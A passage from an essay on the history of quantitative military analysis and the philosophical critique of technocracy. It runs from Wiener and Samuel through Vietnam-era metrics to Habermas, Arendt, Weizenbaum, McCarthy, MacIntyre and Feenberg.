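In May 1960 Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, questioned whether people would always have the chance to do that. In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", published in *Science*, he worried about machines that learn, such as a program that had learned to beat its author at draughts (checkers). He imagined a similar machine that learned nuclear strategy from war games. If the rules for scoring the games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while destroying the country.

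Wiener's second concern was speed. People may understand how a machine works only after it has done damage, just as a driver may see a wall too late to stop. If a machine acts too fast for anyone to interrupt it, he argued, people had better be sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they want.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the draughts program, published a refutation in September. He wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are those of the programmer, or follow from them by rules the programmer also supplied.

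Samuel was right that the machine had no will, but Wiener's argument depended only on a badly stated purpose and too little time to restate it. Samuel's own program shows that his principle leaves open whether the programmer has judged what his rules produce. The program judged a position by adding up weighted features of the board. Samuel listed the possible features and fixed the weight for having more pieces than the opponent, which kept the program trying to win. The program adjusted the other weights by playing. Those weights followed from Samuel's rules, but he had not considered each one and decided that it was right, and the program played better than he did.

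Under Samuel's principle, automating a weapon moves judgement to the programmer. Wiener could accept this and still ask whether the programmer had foreseen the case and, if not, whether anyone could step in. Paxson's study had a purpose built into it that its customers rejected, but it was a paper report and they had months to read it.

### Rapoport and Philip Green

Two books from the mid-1960s attacked the strategists themselves. One was *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) by Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who worked on game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. He thought the theory was valuable mainly because it showed where strategic calculation fails.

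His favourite example was the prisoner's dilemma. Two hostile powers each choose whether to arm or disarm. Whatever the other does, each is safer if it arms, so a strategist who advises only one side will always recommend arming. Yet both would be better off if they both disarmed. More careful calculation by either side does not help as long as each asks only what is best for itself.

Rapoport also objected to the numbers strategists used. A strategist who compares policies by expected value needs a probability of nuclear war and a value for each way it might end. There is no record of nuclear wars from which to estimate the probability, and the values are moral opinions expressed as numbers. He thought strategists could do this work only by not thinking of the victims as people. He compared them with chess players, who would lose interest in the championship if they came to see the pieces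 as living beings.

One reply to Rapoport is that a government must still make decisions even if it refuses to estimate. If it keeps any bombers, it has to choose how many and where to base them, and a minister who will not state a probability still acts as though he had one. Schelling used the same mathematics to study how enemies might limit or avoid a war. Rapoport's criticism is stronger against people who treat the conflict and its aims as fixed than against calculation itself.

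In *Deadly Logic* (1966), the political scientist Philip Green (not the Green who studied human-oversight policies) accused deterrence theorists of concealing political judgements. He accepted that systems analysis could help with limited technical choices, but argued that these theorists started from disputed political premises, for example about Soviet intentions or about whether a state may threaten to kill millions of civilians, and then presented their conclusions as scientific findings. One of his targets was Herman Kahn, who had left RAND after publishing *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). A table in Kahn's book pairs numbers of American dead with the years the economy would need to recover, from 2 million dead and one year to 160 million dead and a century. Even if every figure were accurate, the table would not show that economic recovery is the right measure of what a nuclear war would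 do to a country.

Some of the premises were explicit. Half of RAND's short 1948 report on air defence was about assumptions, including that American laws and traditions ruled out a massive surprise attack on the Soviet Union. A citizen could have disputed that premise but needed clearance to read it, so secrecy may have done as much as mathematics to keep such premises out of political debate.

### Grading the hamlets

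Robert McNamara brought the method into the centre of government when he became Secretary of Defense in 1961. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cost/Effectiveness* notes the irony that his staff's expertise came from RAND, which the Air Force had created. Hitch became the Pentagon's comptroller, and Alain Enthoven, another RAND economist, came to head its Systems Analysis office.

In Vietnam the Americans were fighting guerrillas, so a front line on a map could not show who was winning. McNamara asked for a way to measure the government's control of the countryside, and the Hamlet Evaluation System began operating in January 1967. Each month the American adviser in every district graded the hamlets there, more than 12,000 in all, on 18 indicators. The indicators came in six groups of three:

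- Viet Cong military activity
- Viet Cong political activity and subversion
- the strength of the government's own security forces
- local administration and politics
- health, education and welfare
- economic development

The adviser gave each indicator a letter from A (best) to E, and a computer averaged them into a grade for the hamlet. Hamlets under Viet Cong control got a V. Officials then added up the population in hamlets graded A, B or C and called these people "relatively secure".

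The average gave security and development equal weight. Suppose A counts as 5 and E as 1. A hamlet with D on all nine security indicators and B on all nine of the others scores (9 × 2 + 9 × 4) / 18 = 3, which is a C. Its people therefore count as relatively secure because they have a clinic and a good rice harvest, even though guerrillas may visit every night. Whoever designed the form had decided, perhaps without noticing, that a clinic could compensate for guerrillas. Much of the headline figure also depended on the decision to draw the line for "relatively secure" below C instead of below B.

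The letter grades came from advisers who had dozens of hamlets to cover, usually spoke little Vietnamese and went home after a year. Their superiors wanted progress. The revised version introduced in 1970 was meant to address this. Advisers now answered multiple-choice factual questions, such as whether armed enemies had entered the hamlet that month, and a computer in Saigon calculated the grades. The advisers did not know how an answer would affect the grade, so they could not easily aim for a particular one.

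The computer combined the answers using Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of each grade as evidence comes in:

**P(grade | answers) ∝ P(grade) × P(answer 1 | grade) × P(answer 2 | grade) × …**

To take invented numbers, suppose that experts think Viet Cong tax collectors visit 60 per cent of D hamlets in a month but only 10 per cent of B hamlets. If B and D start out equally likely, a report of tax collectors makes D six times as likely as B. Suppose the experts also think that the hamlet chief sleeps at home in 90 per cent of B hamlets and 30 per cent of D hamlets. If he does, that favours B by three to one, and D remains twice as likely overall. (Multiplying in this way assumes that the answers are independent once the grade is known. If tax collectors keep hamlet chiefs away, the method counts some of the evidence twice.)

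The weights in the new system therefore reflected the opinions of people with experience of the pacification programme about what a secure hamlet looks like. Their judgement had replaced the adviser's overall impression. This had some merit, since all hamlets were now held to the same standard and an ambitious major had less room to inflate his own results. But an adviser who knew that a hamlet was quiet because its leaders had made a deal with the Viet Cong could report this only if one of the questions covered it. The grade also did not measure what villagers wanted, and the Americans set up a separate opinion survey for that.

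The system could record setbacks. After the Tet offensive in early 1968, the share of the population it classed as relatively secure fell from about 67 per cent to about 60. Researchers with no stake in the war also made use of its records. Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas used the revised grades in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011), and found that bombing had shifted control of hamlets towards the Viet Cong. Anyone with access to the computer in Saigon could have looked for the same pattern during the war.

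### Igloo White

The other system had the narrower purpose of stopping trucks. North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through the jungles of Laos. In 1966 a group of scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that bombing the North was not working and proposed a barrier of sensors instead. McNamara took up the idea, and it grew into Operation Igloo White.

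*Kill Chain* (2026), an essay on the history of military targeting, puts the cost at a billion dollars a year and the number of sensors at 20,000. Aircraft dropped the sensors along the trail. Seismic sensors buried themselves in the ground with only an antenna showing, disguised as a plant, while acoustic ones often hung in the trees by their parachutes. Aircraft circling overhead relayed the signals to Nakhon Phanom, an air base in Thailand, where IBM 360 computers processed them.

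The sensors lay in strings along the roads, so the computers could estimate a convoy's speed from when it passed each one. If trucks took four minutes to cover the kilometre between two sensors, they were travelling at 15 kilometres an hour and would reach a point 10 kilometres further on in 40 minutes. Controllers sent aircraft to intercept them there.

A seismic sensor measures ground vibration, which both trucks and ox carts cause. According to *Kill Chain*, the North Vietnamese played recordings of truck engines, drove animals past the sensors, and hung buckets of urine in the trees to confuse detectors that worked by smell.

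The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks over the whole campaign. The Air Force historian Bernard Nalty later described the service's computations as "an exercise in metaphysics rather than mathematics". The CIA objected that the claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks thought to exist in all of North Vietnam. This does not quite disprove the claims, since the Air Force could hit a damaged truck again after it was repaired, and China and the Soviet Union were sending new ones. But daytime reconnaissance flights could not find the wrecks, and Air Force personnel joked that a monster, the Great Laotian Truck Eater, must be carrying them off.

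The number of trucks reported destroyed depended on what counted as destroyed. For a time, crews of the gunships that hunted trucks at night could claim a kill for a direct hit, on the untested assumption that such a hit destroyed the truck. In 1971 the Air Force fired on parked trucks as a test, found that many survived direct hits, and tightened the definition so that a truck had to burn or explode.

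*Kill Chain* argues that the system's output was the only measure of its performance and that nobody outside it had the standing to challenge the result. The first part goes too far, given the CIA's estimate and the missing wrecks. The evidence fits the second part better. People checked the claims and disbelieved them, but the campaign went on until 1972, so the review stage was weak because it lacked authority, not information. The count also didn't measure whether the campaign was achieving its aim of keeping supplies from reaching the South. In spring 1972 North Vietnam invaded with tanks and heavy artillery, some of which had come down the trail.

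### The case for the analysts

Hannah Arendt and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum drew wider lessons from Vietnam about expert rule, but the best-known diagnosis came from the pollster Daniel Yankelovich. In the early 1970s he described the four steps of what he called the McNamara fallacy. First, people measure what is easy to measure. Second, they ignore the rest or give it an arbitrary number. Third, they presume that what they cannot measure is unimportant, and fourth, that it does not exist.

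The count of enemy dead fits his description well. General William Westmoreland's strategy was to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, so superiors judged units by the bodies they reported. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later surveyed army generals who had commanded in Vietnam, and 61 per cent said the count was often inflated. Rewarding units for high counts also gives soldiers a reason to kill civilians or to report dead civilians as guerrillas.

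Enthoven and his former assistant K. Wayne Smith answered the critics in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). They did not claim that analysis could replace judgement. They argued that every recommendation about defence rests on assumptions, and that an officer who relies on experience keeps his assumptions in his head, where nobody can examine them. An analyst has to write down his assumptions, data and calculations, so that an opponent can retrace the steps and find the mistake. Officers also had little experience of nuclear war to rely on, and Enthoven reportedly told one general, "I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have."

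Their best example came from Europe. Military planners had long said that NATO could not resist the Soviet army without nuclear weapons, because it had far fewer divisions than the Soviet Union's 175. Enthoven's office asked how many men and how much equipment a division contained. Many Soviet divisions existed largely on paper, and even a full one was much smaller than an American one. The policy of using nuclear weapons early had rested partly on the unexamined assumption that all divisions were equal.

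Enthoven and Smith argued that the Vietnam War had suffered from too little analysis. Their office had no part in Vietnam policy before mid-1965, when President Johnson was already sending large numbers of combat troops. In 1967 Westmoreland asked for up to 200,000 more. The office studied how fights began and reported that organised enemy attacks had started more than 80 per cent of those involving a company or more. If the enemy usually chose when to fight, they could limit their losses by fighting less, and extra American troops would not wear them down. The analysts had found an assumption on which the whole strategy depended, and which experienced commanders had missed or preferred not to mention. Johnson approved only part of the request, partly for political reasons, and the strategy of attrition continued.

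The episode supports the claim that analysis exposes assumptions, but it does not show that anyone acts on them once they are exposed. Analysis also did not always expose its assumptions to the people affected. The weights in the revised hamlet grades were explicit, but neither the advisers who supplied the answers nor the Vietnamese whose homes were graded could see them. The public heard what percentage of people were secure, but not what a C grade allowed. Enthoven and Smith's defence works only if critics can read the analysis, and in wartime most of the people with reason to object could not.

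Analysts also worked on the alternatives they were given. Enthoven's office could ask whether more troops would raise enemy losses, but it was not assigned to ask whether the United States should be fighting in Vietnam. Others did consider that question, including McNamara, after whom the fallacy is named. In May 1967 he sent Johnson a memorandum against expanding the war. It described the world's greatest power killing or seriously injuring 1,000 non-combatants a week in a cause whose merits were hotly disputed, and called the picture "not a pretty one". McNamara continued to defend the war in public, and the memorandum stayed secret until the Pentagon Papers were leaked in 1971.

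## The philosophical case against technocracy, 1963–1983

Several philosophers and social critics argued against technocracy, or government in which experts or their methods settle questions that citizens or politicians would otherwise decide. They thought experts had too much power over political decisions, even when their figures were good. Hannah Arendt and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that calculation had taken the place of judgement, which, read literally, means that judgement had been eliminated. Jürgen Habermas, Alasdair MacIntyre and Donald Schön wrote mainly about judgements hidden behind expertise, so their work supports concealment rather than elimination. Herbert Marcuse and Andrew Feenberg located the judgement in the design of the technology itself, which is a form of relocation. Most of these arguments support a narrower claim than their best-known sentences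 suggest.

### Habermas on experts and politicians

Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) belonged to the second generation of the Frankfurt School, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Jürgen Habermas*. Horkheimer, from the first generation, had complained that modern people could no longer reason about ends, and Habermas set out to show that they could. In his 1963 essay "The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion", he described three ways of dividing the work between expert and politician. The benefit office with its fraud score can illustrate all three.

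In the **decisionistic** model, which Habermas found in Weber, experts supply the means and the politician chooses the ends. On this view, ultimate ends can't be rationally justified, so choosing them is an act of will. For example, a minister declares that wrongly stopping a payment and missing a fraud are equally bad, and the analysts set the threshold for stopping payments at a 0.5 probability of fraud.

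In the **technocratic** model, the analysts work out the best policy and the minister signs it. Helmut Schelsky, a conservative German sociologist, argued in 1961 that modern states were moving toward this model because technical necessity left their leaders less and less to decide. Habermas conceded that the new methods of systems analysis and decision theory made this look plausible, because they calculated the choice itself as well as giving leaders better tools.

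In the **pragmatistic** model, named after the American pragmatists, above all John Dewey, experts and politicians question each other and the public joins in. Suppose the analysts report that a threshold of 0.5 will cut off payments to 2,000 honest households. Tenants' groups reply that most of the harm comes from stopping the money before telephoning the claimant, so the office decides to telephone claimants before it stops any payments. Its aim has changed from stopping suspicious claims to checking them, which it might never have considered without the analysts' estimate.

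Habermas objected to decisionism because people do not fix their aims before learning what the means will involve, and what they learn can give them good reason to change those aims. Against the technocrats, he argued that calculating what works cannot establish what people ought to want. He also thought that technical progress seems like an independent force only to people who overlook the interests that fund and steer research.

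A decisionist could reply that the minister may have changed her policy because it conflicted with something she already cared about more, such as keeping families housed. She used reason to discover the conflict, but she had still chosen the deeper aim by an act of will. The three models alone don't answer this objection, because they show only that ends and means are harder to separate than Weber supposed. Habermas also needed to show that argument can justify even the deepest aims, and he spent much of the next two decades building a theory meant to do so.

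In "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'" (1968), Habermas explained why the technocratic picture might spread even if it is false.

1. Defenders of early capitalism could present its results as fair exchange between free individuals.
2. Once governments manage the economy to prevent slumps, that defence no longer works. Governments now justify themselves by promising growth and stability.
3. Keeping an economy stable looks like a technical problem, in which everyone shares the goal and only the means are in question.
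4. Technical problems do not need public debate to solve them. Debate could even get in the way, since people might start to question the goal.
5. Governments therefore have a motive to treat practical questions, about how people want to live together, as technical ones, and so to withdraw them from public discussion.

Habermas called the belief in a technocratic state an ideology because it disguises political choices as management. He did not think anyone had built such a state. Officials still make political choices, but citizens stop asking them to justify those choices.

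Suppose, for example, that a central bank can bring inflation down from 8 per cent to 3 per cent by raising interest rates, but that this will eliminate 300,000 jobs for two years. An economic model may predict both figures correctly, but those predictions do not settle whether the trade-off is good for the people who lose their jobs. If the bank announces only that the economy "requires" higher rates, it presents a political choice as a forecast.

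But the fourth step does not always lead to the fifth. Under New Zealand's 1989 central-bank law, the finance minister and the bank's governor publicly agreed an inflation target, and the bank then chose the interest rate. Voters could see the target and blame the minister for it. This is open relocation. A public that leaves railway signalling to engineers also relocates decisions openly, and loses little by it. Habermas's argument applies when officials pass off a disputed goal as an agreed one. That has to be shown case by case, and his essay, a sweeping history of capitalism, offers little evidence about particular decisions.

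Habermas's prediction about the public has also fared badly. Feenberg observes in *The Rational Critique of Rationality* that the technocratic order people expected after the Second World War never came, and that technical questions instead set off lawsuits, demonstrations and political controversies. Habermas had seen some of this himself, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, his essays of the period apply his emerging theory of rationality to the student protest movement and the technocratic structures it attacked. He hoped the students might reopen questions that officials had closed. Their protests suggest that the ideology had a weaker hold than he feared, at least on people with the time and education to resist it.

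### Marcuse and domination by design

Habermas wrote the 1968 essay for Marcuse's seventieth birthday and used it to disagree with him. Marcuse, an older member of the Frankfurt School who had stayed in America, had published *One-Dimensional Man* in 1964. In an essay on Weber from the same year, he wrote that "not only the application of technology but technology itself is domination".

Marcuse argued that a society of masters and servants builds that relationship into its machines. An assembly line, for example, splits work into small movements and sets their pace, so workers must follow it whether a capitalist or a workers' state owns the factory. He extended the point to modern science, which he thought studies nature as something to control and encourages people to see one another in the same way. He concluded that a free society would need a different science and technology.

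Habermas replied that Marcuse had confused two kinds of action: work, in which people act on things by following rules about what is effective, and interaction, in which they deal with one another under shared norms. Every society has to work, so humanity cannot replace technology itself with something gentler, but it can stop treating interaction as work.

Marcuse was inconsistent about whether technology is neutral. He admitted in *One-Dimensional Man* that a computer could serve a capitalist administration as well as a socialist one, then added that technology shapes a whole culture once all production depends on it. The assembly line is evidence of how some people designed some machines, but his conclusion went much further. Habermas's reply, however, comes close to treating every machine as a neutral tool, which is a common complaint against him. Oraldi (2023), in *Technology and Society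 in Habermas' Early Social Theory*, criticises Habermas's conception of technology and looks for a theory that goes beyond instrumentalism.

If Marcuse is right, the judgement in an automated procedure is very hard to trace, because both the person who wrote it and the person who installs it inherited their way of solving problems from generations of engineers and employers. The judgement would then have moved to those earlier people, most of whom are dead and who never met to discuss it.

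### Arendt on planners and judgement

In *On Violence* (1970), Arendt worried about the prestige of the American government's scientific advisers on nuclear war. She complained that "they do not *think*", whereas others had called them cold-blooded for "thinking the unthinkable". She wrote that they often introduced a guess as a hypothesis, treated it as a fact a few paragraphs later, and then derived further "facts" from it until everyone forgot that it had all begun as speculation.

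Hannah Arendt's essay "Lying in Politics" appeared in November 1971, after the leak of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of its Vietnam decisions. She wrote that the problem-solvers in Washington "did not judge; they calculated", and that they were irrationally confident that reality could be calculated.

1. The planners turned the qualities of a situation into quantities and compared outcomes by number.
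2. Much of what mattered in Vietnam, including its history and what its people wanted, did not fit into such numbers.
3. When reports from the field contradicted the theories, the planners kept the theories.
4. They had therefore put calculation in the place of judgement, and lost touch with the facts as a result.

The third premise accounts for most of the damage, and it has little to do with arithmetic. Arendt herself stressed that the intelligence agencies had often reported accurately. Washington justified the war partly by the domino theory, which held that if South Vietnam fell, its neighbours would follow one after another. In 1964 the CIA told President Johnson that probably no country except perhaps Cambodia would quickly fall in this way. Enthoven's analysts later found that the enemy started most of the fighting, which undermined the strategy of attrition. In both cases analysts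 had the facts right and their superiors went ahead anyway, so too much calculation does not explain the error.

Other documents in the Pentagon Papers show officials making moral and political judgements. In March 1965 John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, gave percentages for America's aims in Vietnam: 70 per cent to avoid a humiliating defeat, 20 per cent to keep territory out of Chinese hands, and 10 per cent to give the South Vietnamese a better and freer life. These percentages expressed his opinion that America's reputation mattered seven times as much as the welfare of the people it claimed to be defending. They were not used in any equation. Secrecy kept the public from seeing what he had decided, so this is evidence that officials judged badly and concealed it, but not that their judgement had been eliminated.

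In *On Violence*, Arendt also defines bureaucracy as "rule by Nobody", a system of offices in which no one is answerable. This definition is in tension with her verdict on Eichmann, since she had rejected his plea that he was only a cog. The two are consistent if "rule by Nobody" describes the experience of a citizen looking for someone to complain to, because the officials she cannot reach still act, and a court may still try them.

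Arendt's theory of judgement makes clearer what the planners lacked. She developed it in essays and in her 1970 lectures on Kant, but died in December 1975 before writing the book that would have completed it. She borrowed Kant's idea of reflective judgement, in which a person starts from the case without a rule to apply. She added that people do this well by imagining the matter from the standpoints of others who are absent, and that the more standpoints they consider, the better founded their opinions will be.

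In a lecture from the mid-1960s, Arendt described an observer who looks at a slum dwelling and asks how she would feel if she had to live there. Her judgement may differ from that of the residents, who may have grown so used to the place that it no longer outrages them. She is doing more than counting opinions or sharing feelings, because she imagines herself in their position but still thinks for herself. She then offers her judgement to others in the hope that they will agree, though it cannot compel agreement as a proof can.

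By this standard McNaughton failed, because he gave the South Vietnamese a weight without considering how the war looked to them. A formula cannot consider other people's viewpoints either, since it contains only what somebody has already put into it, but the person who writes it can. An analyst setting the ratio of harms in the benefit office could imagine receiving the letter that stops her rent, and might then choose a different ratio. Arendt's theory therefore gives no reason to think that calculation excludes judgement, though it does show that judgement can be missing when the people who choose the aim and write the rule never think about those it affects.

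Habermas argued in 1977 that Arendt had separated knowledge from opinion so sharply that reasons could not connect them, which makes it hard to say why one person's judgement is better than another's. Imagining someone else's position is also a poor substitute for asking them about it, because an official in Washington could picture a villager's life in great detail and get it entirely wrong.

### Weizenbaum's two arguments

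*The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) traces Arendt's influence on Weizenbaum, whose *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) quotes her lines about the planners. Weizenbaum, an MIT professor who had fled Berlin with his Jewish family at 13, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations, in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, parodied a psychotherapist who mostly repeats the patient's words as questions. The program searched each sentence for keywords and ranked them. "Everybody" outranked "I", so a user who complained that everybody laughed at her might be asked whom in particular she was thinking of.

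Weizenbaum knew how simple his program ELIZA was, and he was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. He was more alarmed that some psychiatrists saw it as a prototype for automated therapy. In 1966, Kenneth Colby and two colleagues suggested that a computer system might one day handle several hundred patients an hour.

According to the Social Science Research Council's entry on Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation*, the book's central distinction is between deciding, a computational activity that someone can program, and choosing, which is the product of judgement. A chess program decides on a move by applying its rules to the position, while a person who gives up chess to look after a sick parent has chosen. Weizenbaum wrote that a computer's verdict should not be called judgement, because its logic could have only one outcome.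 That reason is weak on its own, since adding a random number to the program would not make it wise, and a conscientious judge might also be able to reach only one verdict on the evidence.

He had a better argument, which does not depend on computers being stupid.

1. People learn what matters to other people by growing up and living among them.
2. A computer has to acquire its knowledge in some other way, so its intelligence will remain alien to ours in certain human affairs, however great it becomes.
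3. Some tasks, such as sentencing a criminal or treating a troubled mind, require an understanding that comes from sharing a human life.
4. We therefore ought not to give those tasks to computers, even if they could perform them.

Readers often miss the concession in the second premise. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum quoted his own statement that he saw no way to put a limit on a computer's intelligence. His objection was ethical. Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024) quotes him as saying that computers might sometimes get the answer right, though "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

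If a judge tossed a coin to choose between two sentences and it landed on the just one, the defendant would still have a grievance, because the court owes him reasons as well as the right result. The example supports Weizenbaum only if a computer's grounds are as irrelevant to the case as a coin's, and a program could weigh exactly the facts that the law requires a judge to weigh. Weizenbaum would have to say that a judge also needs to understand, as a human being, what prison or shame is like. Many people believe this, but how much such understanding affects the sentences judges pass is uncertain.

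In the same passage, Weizenbaum also drew the weaker conclusion that, since nobody can "now" make computers wise, we ought not "now" to give them tasks that demand wisdom. Better machines could overturn this conclusion, but not the "always and necessarily" claim. The historian Philipp Sarasin (2022) revisited the book and found its argument sweeping and contradictory, and this passage shows one reason why.

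Weizenbaum's second argument concerns responsibility. Teams write large programs over many years, patch them repeatedly and then move on to other jobs, until nobody understands the whole program. Meanwhile, the organisation arranges its work around it. *Eliza's World* (Carr, 2008) highlights his warning that a computer can become impossible to remove from the structures it enters. Weizenbaum had already concluded in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", and that nobody therefore has a basis for challenging it.

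This confuses two meanings of responsibility, being liable for a decision and being able to explain it. A company can be liable for a boiler that its directors do not understand, and a law could make a ministry liable for its software in the same way. If the cleaner asks why the office stopped her rent and nobody there can find out, she may be compensated, but she will not get an explanation. Weizenbaum's premises support only the claim that explanations are lost, which weakens the review stage.

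His own most striking example points to concealment. In 1969 and 1970 the United States secretly bombed Cambodia, and officials had the Pentagon's computers turn the real reports into false ones that placed the strikes in South Vietnam. When this came out in 1973, Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it was unfortunate "that we had to become slaves to these damned computers". The computers had done what officials wanted, and the episode shows that people who can account for what a machine does can find it useful to present the machine as unaccountable.

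### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, called his review of Weizenbaum's book "An Unreasonable Book". In an early draft, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and then contradicted them, which made it hard to tell what he thought. McCarthy also read the book as an attack on science. Weizenbaum denied this and said he objected to treating science, religion or any other single system as the only legitimate way of seeing the world.

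McCarthy and Weizenbaum disagreed less about psychotherapy than their tone suggested. In his published review, McCarthy argued that a computer therapist would be moral if it cured people, though he doubted that anyone knew how to build one. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and that a patient who confides in a machine may come to see himself as a mere object. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) wrote that a treatment that destroys essential parts of someone's personality does not cure him. Both therefore counted damage to the patient's sense of himself against the treatment, but they disagreed about whether it would happen. McCarthy wanted the usual medical tests of efficacy and side effects, which could measure harm to patients. Weizenbaum thought the damage was inevitable and would spread from patients to the whole culture,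 where such tests could hardly measure it.

McCarthy argued against the premise about alien intelligence by citing people who are deaf, blind and unable to speak, who develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's despite having far less experience. Their example shows that a mind can do without much of the usual input, but not that it can do without a body or a family, since these people have both.

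McCarthy had once asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, a question Weizenbaum quotes with horror in his book. In his review of the book, McCarthy stood by the question but added that the telling might take a long time and that the knowledge should be something one person can reliably teach another. The second qualification concedes a good deal to Weizenbaum, who was talking about whatever an experienced judge has learned but cannot reliably teach. McCarthy's defenders can answer that courts should be wary of knowledge nobody can state, since prejudice also feels like experience to the person who has it.

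McCarthy's most useful point was that if the Defense Department puts wrong assumptions into a computer program and gets wrong answers, the fault lies with the assumptions, not with rationality. He said the same of Meadows, whose team had used a computer model to forecast the limits of economic growth. This answers anyone who thinks the Vietnam War discredited quantitative reasoning itself. It does not settle who will notice that the assumptions are wrong, which was Weizenbaum's concern when he wrote about incomprehensible programs.

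Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, took up that concern, arguing that competent managers understand their programs and can override them, and that a program which shows its reasoning is less dangerous. He was helping to build such a program, MYCIN, at Stanford. It recommended antibiotics by applying several hundred rules obtained from doctors, and users who asked why it needed a piece of information were shown the rule it was applying. In "Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer" (1979), Victor Yu and colleagues had eight specialists rate treatments for ten cases of meningitis without knowing who or what had proposed them. The specialists found 65 per cent of MYCIN's choices acceptable, while the figures for five Stanford faculty members ranged from 42.5 to 62.5 per cent.

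MYCIN shows that judgement can be moved into a program openly, since it put doctors' judgement into written rules that another doctor could read and reject. But choosing an antibiotic is very different from sentencing a defendant, and a few hundred rules are easier to inspect than the programs Weizenbaum had in mind. Weizenbaum partly accepted that programs can be open to inspection, and Berry quotes him as saying that even huge systems can be comprehensible if they are models of very robust theories. Rosenberg and Weizenbaum's *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a 1980 MIT report, argues that the less people understand a system, the more they have to trust it.

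McCarthy also asked who would enforce Weizenbaum's limits. The book called some research obscene, and McCarthy wanted to know how a graduate student could be sure his own work was not. He feared that vague moral language would give power to whoever claimed the right to interpret it. Weizenbaum replied that people do not need expert guidance on moral questions, so no priesthood was necessary. But if a society forbids computers to do certain tasks, somebody must still decide which ones. That is a political judgement, and Weizenbaum did not say how to make it.

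### Schön and MacIntyre on expertise

Schön, who taught at MIT, thought that professionals misunderstood their own work. In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) he used "technical rationality" for the view that professionals solve problems by applying scientific theory and technique to reach goals that are already set. He objected that somebody has to define the problem first. Engineers can calculate how best to build a road once they know which road to build. To decide that, they have to sort through tangled questions of geography, money and politics, and they face such questions again if the finished road destroys a neighbourhood.

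To show how people cope, Schön analysed a recorded session in which an architecture teacher he called Quist helped a student named Petra, who could not make her design for a school fit a sloping site. Quist drew a new arrangement of classrooms, saw what it did to the slope, and used the result to redefine the problem. Schön called this reflection-in-action. He thought good therapists, planners and managers did something similar, often without being able to describe it.

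Schön also cited Russell Ackoff, a founder of operations research who had turned against what the field had become. Ackoff complained that managers face "messes", or tangles of interacting problems, while his colleagues looked for problems that suited their mathematics. On this account, professionals who accept technical rationality overlook their own judgement, because they make choices in setting a problem but remember only the solution. Their judgement may also weaken, because people who believe that real knowledge is technical may stop attending to what their technique leaves out. Schön's cases show that skilled people set problems as well as solve them, but not that they set them well, since he chose practitioners he already admired. An official's confident feel for a situation may be no more reliable than a bad statistic.

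MacIntyre, a Scottish philosopher working in America, denied that managers had much expertise at all. *After Virtue* (1981) treats the bureaucratic manager as a typical figure of modern life, who takes ends as given and claims authority because he knows how to reach them efficiently. MacIntyre's argument has this form:

1. The manager's authority rests on his claim to be effective at controlling what people and organisations do.
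2. To have that ability he would need lawlike generalisations that predict human behaviour.
3. Social science has found none.
4. The manager's authority therefore rests on a fiction, behind which he imposes his own will or someone else's.

To support the third premise, MacIntyre discussed some of social science's best-known findings. One was Oscar Newman's claim that crime in blocks of flats increases with the height of the building up to thirteen floors and then levels off. Social scientists keep such claims even when they know of exceptions, and they cannot say exactly when the claims hold. One reason MacIntyre gave to expect this is that nobody can predict a radically new invention, because describing the wheel in advance would already be inventing it. He concluded that "the most effective bureaucrat is the best actor".

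The second premise is too strong. An insurer can predict roughly how many young drivers will crash next year, and set its premiums accordingly, without knowing any law of human behaviour. MacIntyre allowed that social life contains such statistical regularities, so a manager's authority depends on how accurate his predictions are, which people can check. His claim to authority would be reasonable unless he claims more accuracy than his record supports, which would make it fraudulent, as with the Air Force's truck counts.

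Better forecasts would only partly justify the manager's authority, because predicting well gives him no special authority to decide what the organisation is for. MacIntyre's argument that appeals to expertise conceal moral choices is most convincing when an executive says that efficiency requires some people to lose their jobs, and treats his figures as though they settled whom the organisation should benefit.

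### Feenberg on design

Feenberg, an American philosopher who studied under Marcuse, tried to keep what was right in his teacher's view without requiring a new science. He began to set out the position at length in *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991). He starts from the fact that more than one design will usually do a job. Technical considerations rule out the designs that fail, but some group's interests or values determine which of the working designs is chosen. Later engineers inherit that design as the ordinary way of making the thing. Design is therefore political, and people outside the profession can have a legitimate say in it.

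His best example is the steamboat boiler. Exploding boilers killed thousands of Americans in the first half of the nineteenth century. Thicker walls and better valves cost money, and for decades owners preferred the risk, which fell partly on their passengers. In 1852 Congress imposed stricter standards and inspection. Engineers afterwards took the safer boiler for granted, and nobody now thinks of it as a compromise between engineering and politics. But people had to win that standard against opposition, and the earlier design had also embodied a judgement about how much a passenger's life was worth.

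Users of the French Minitel changed its design after its release. The telephone authority began distributing small terminals to households in the early 1980s, mainly so that people could look up information. Users began exchanging messages with strangers, which became one of the network's most popular uses.

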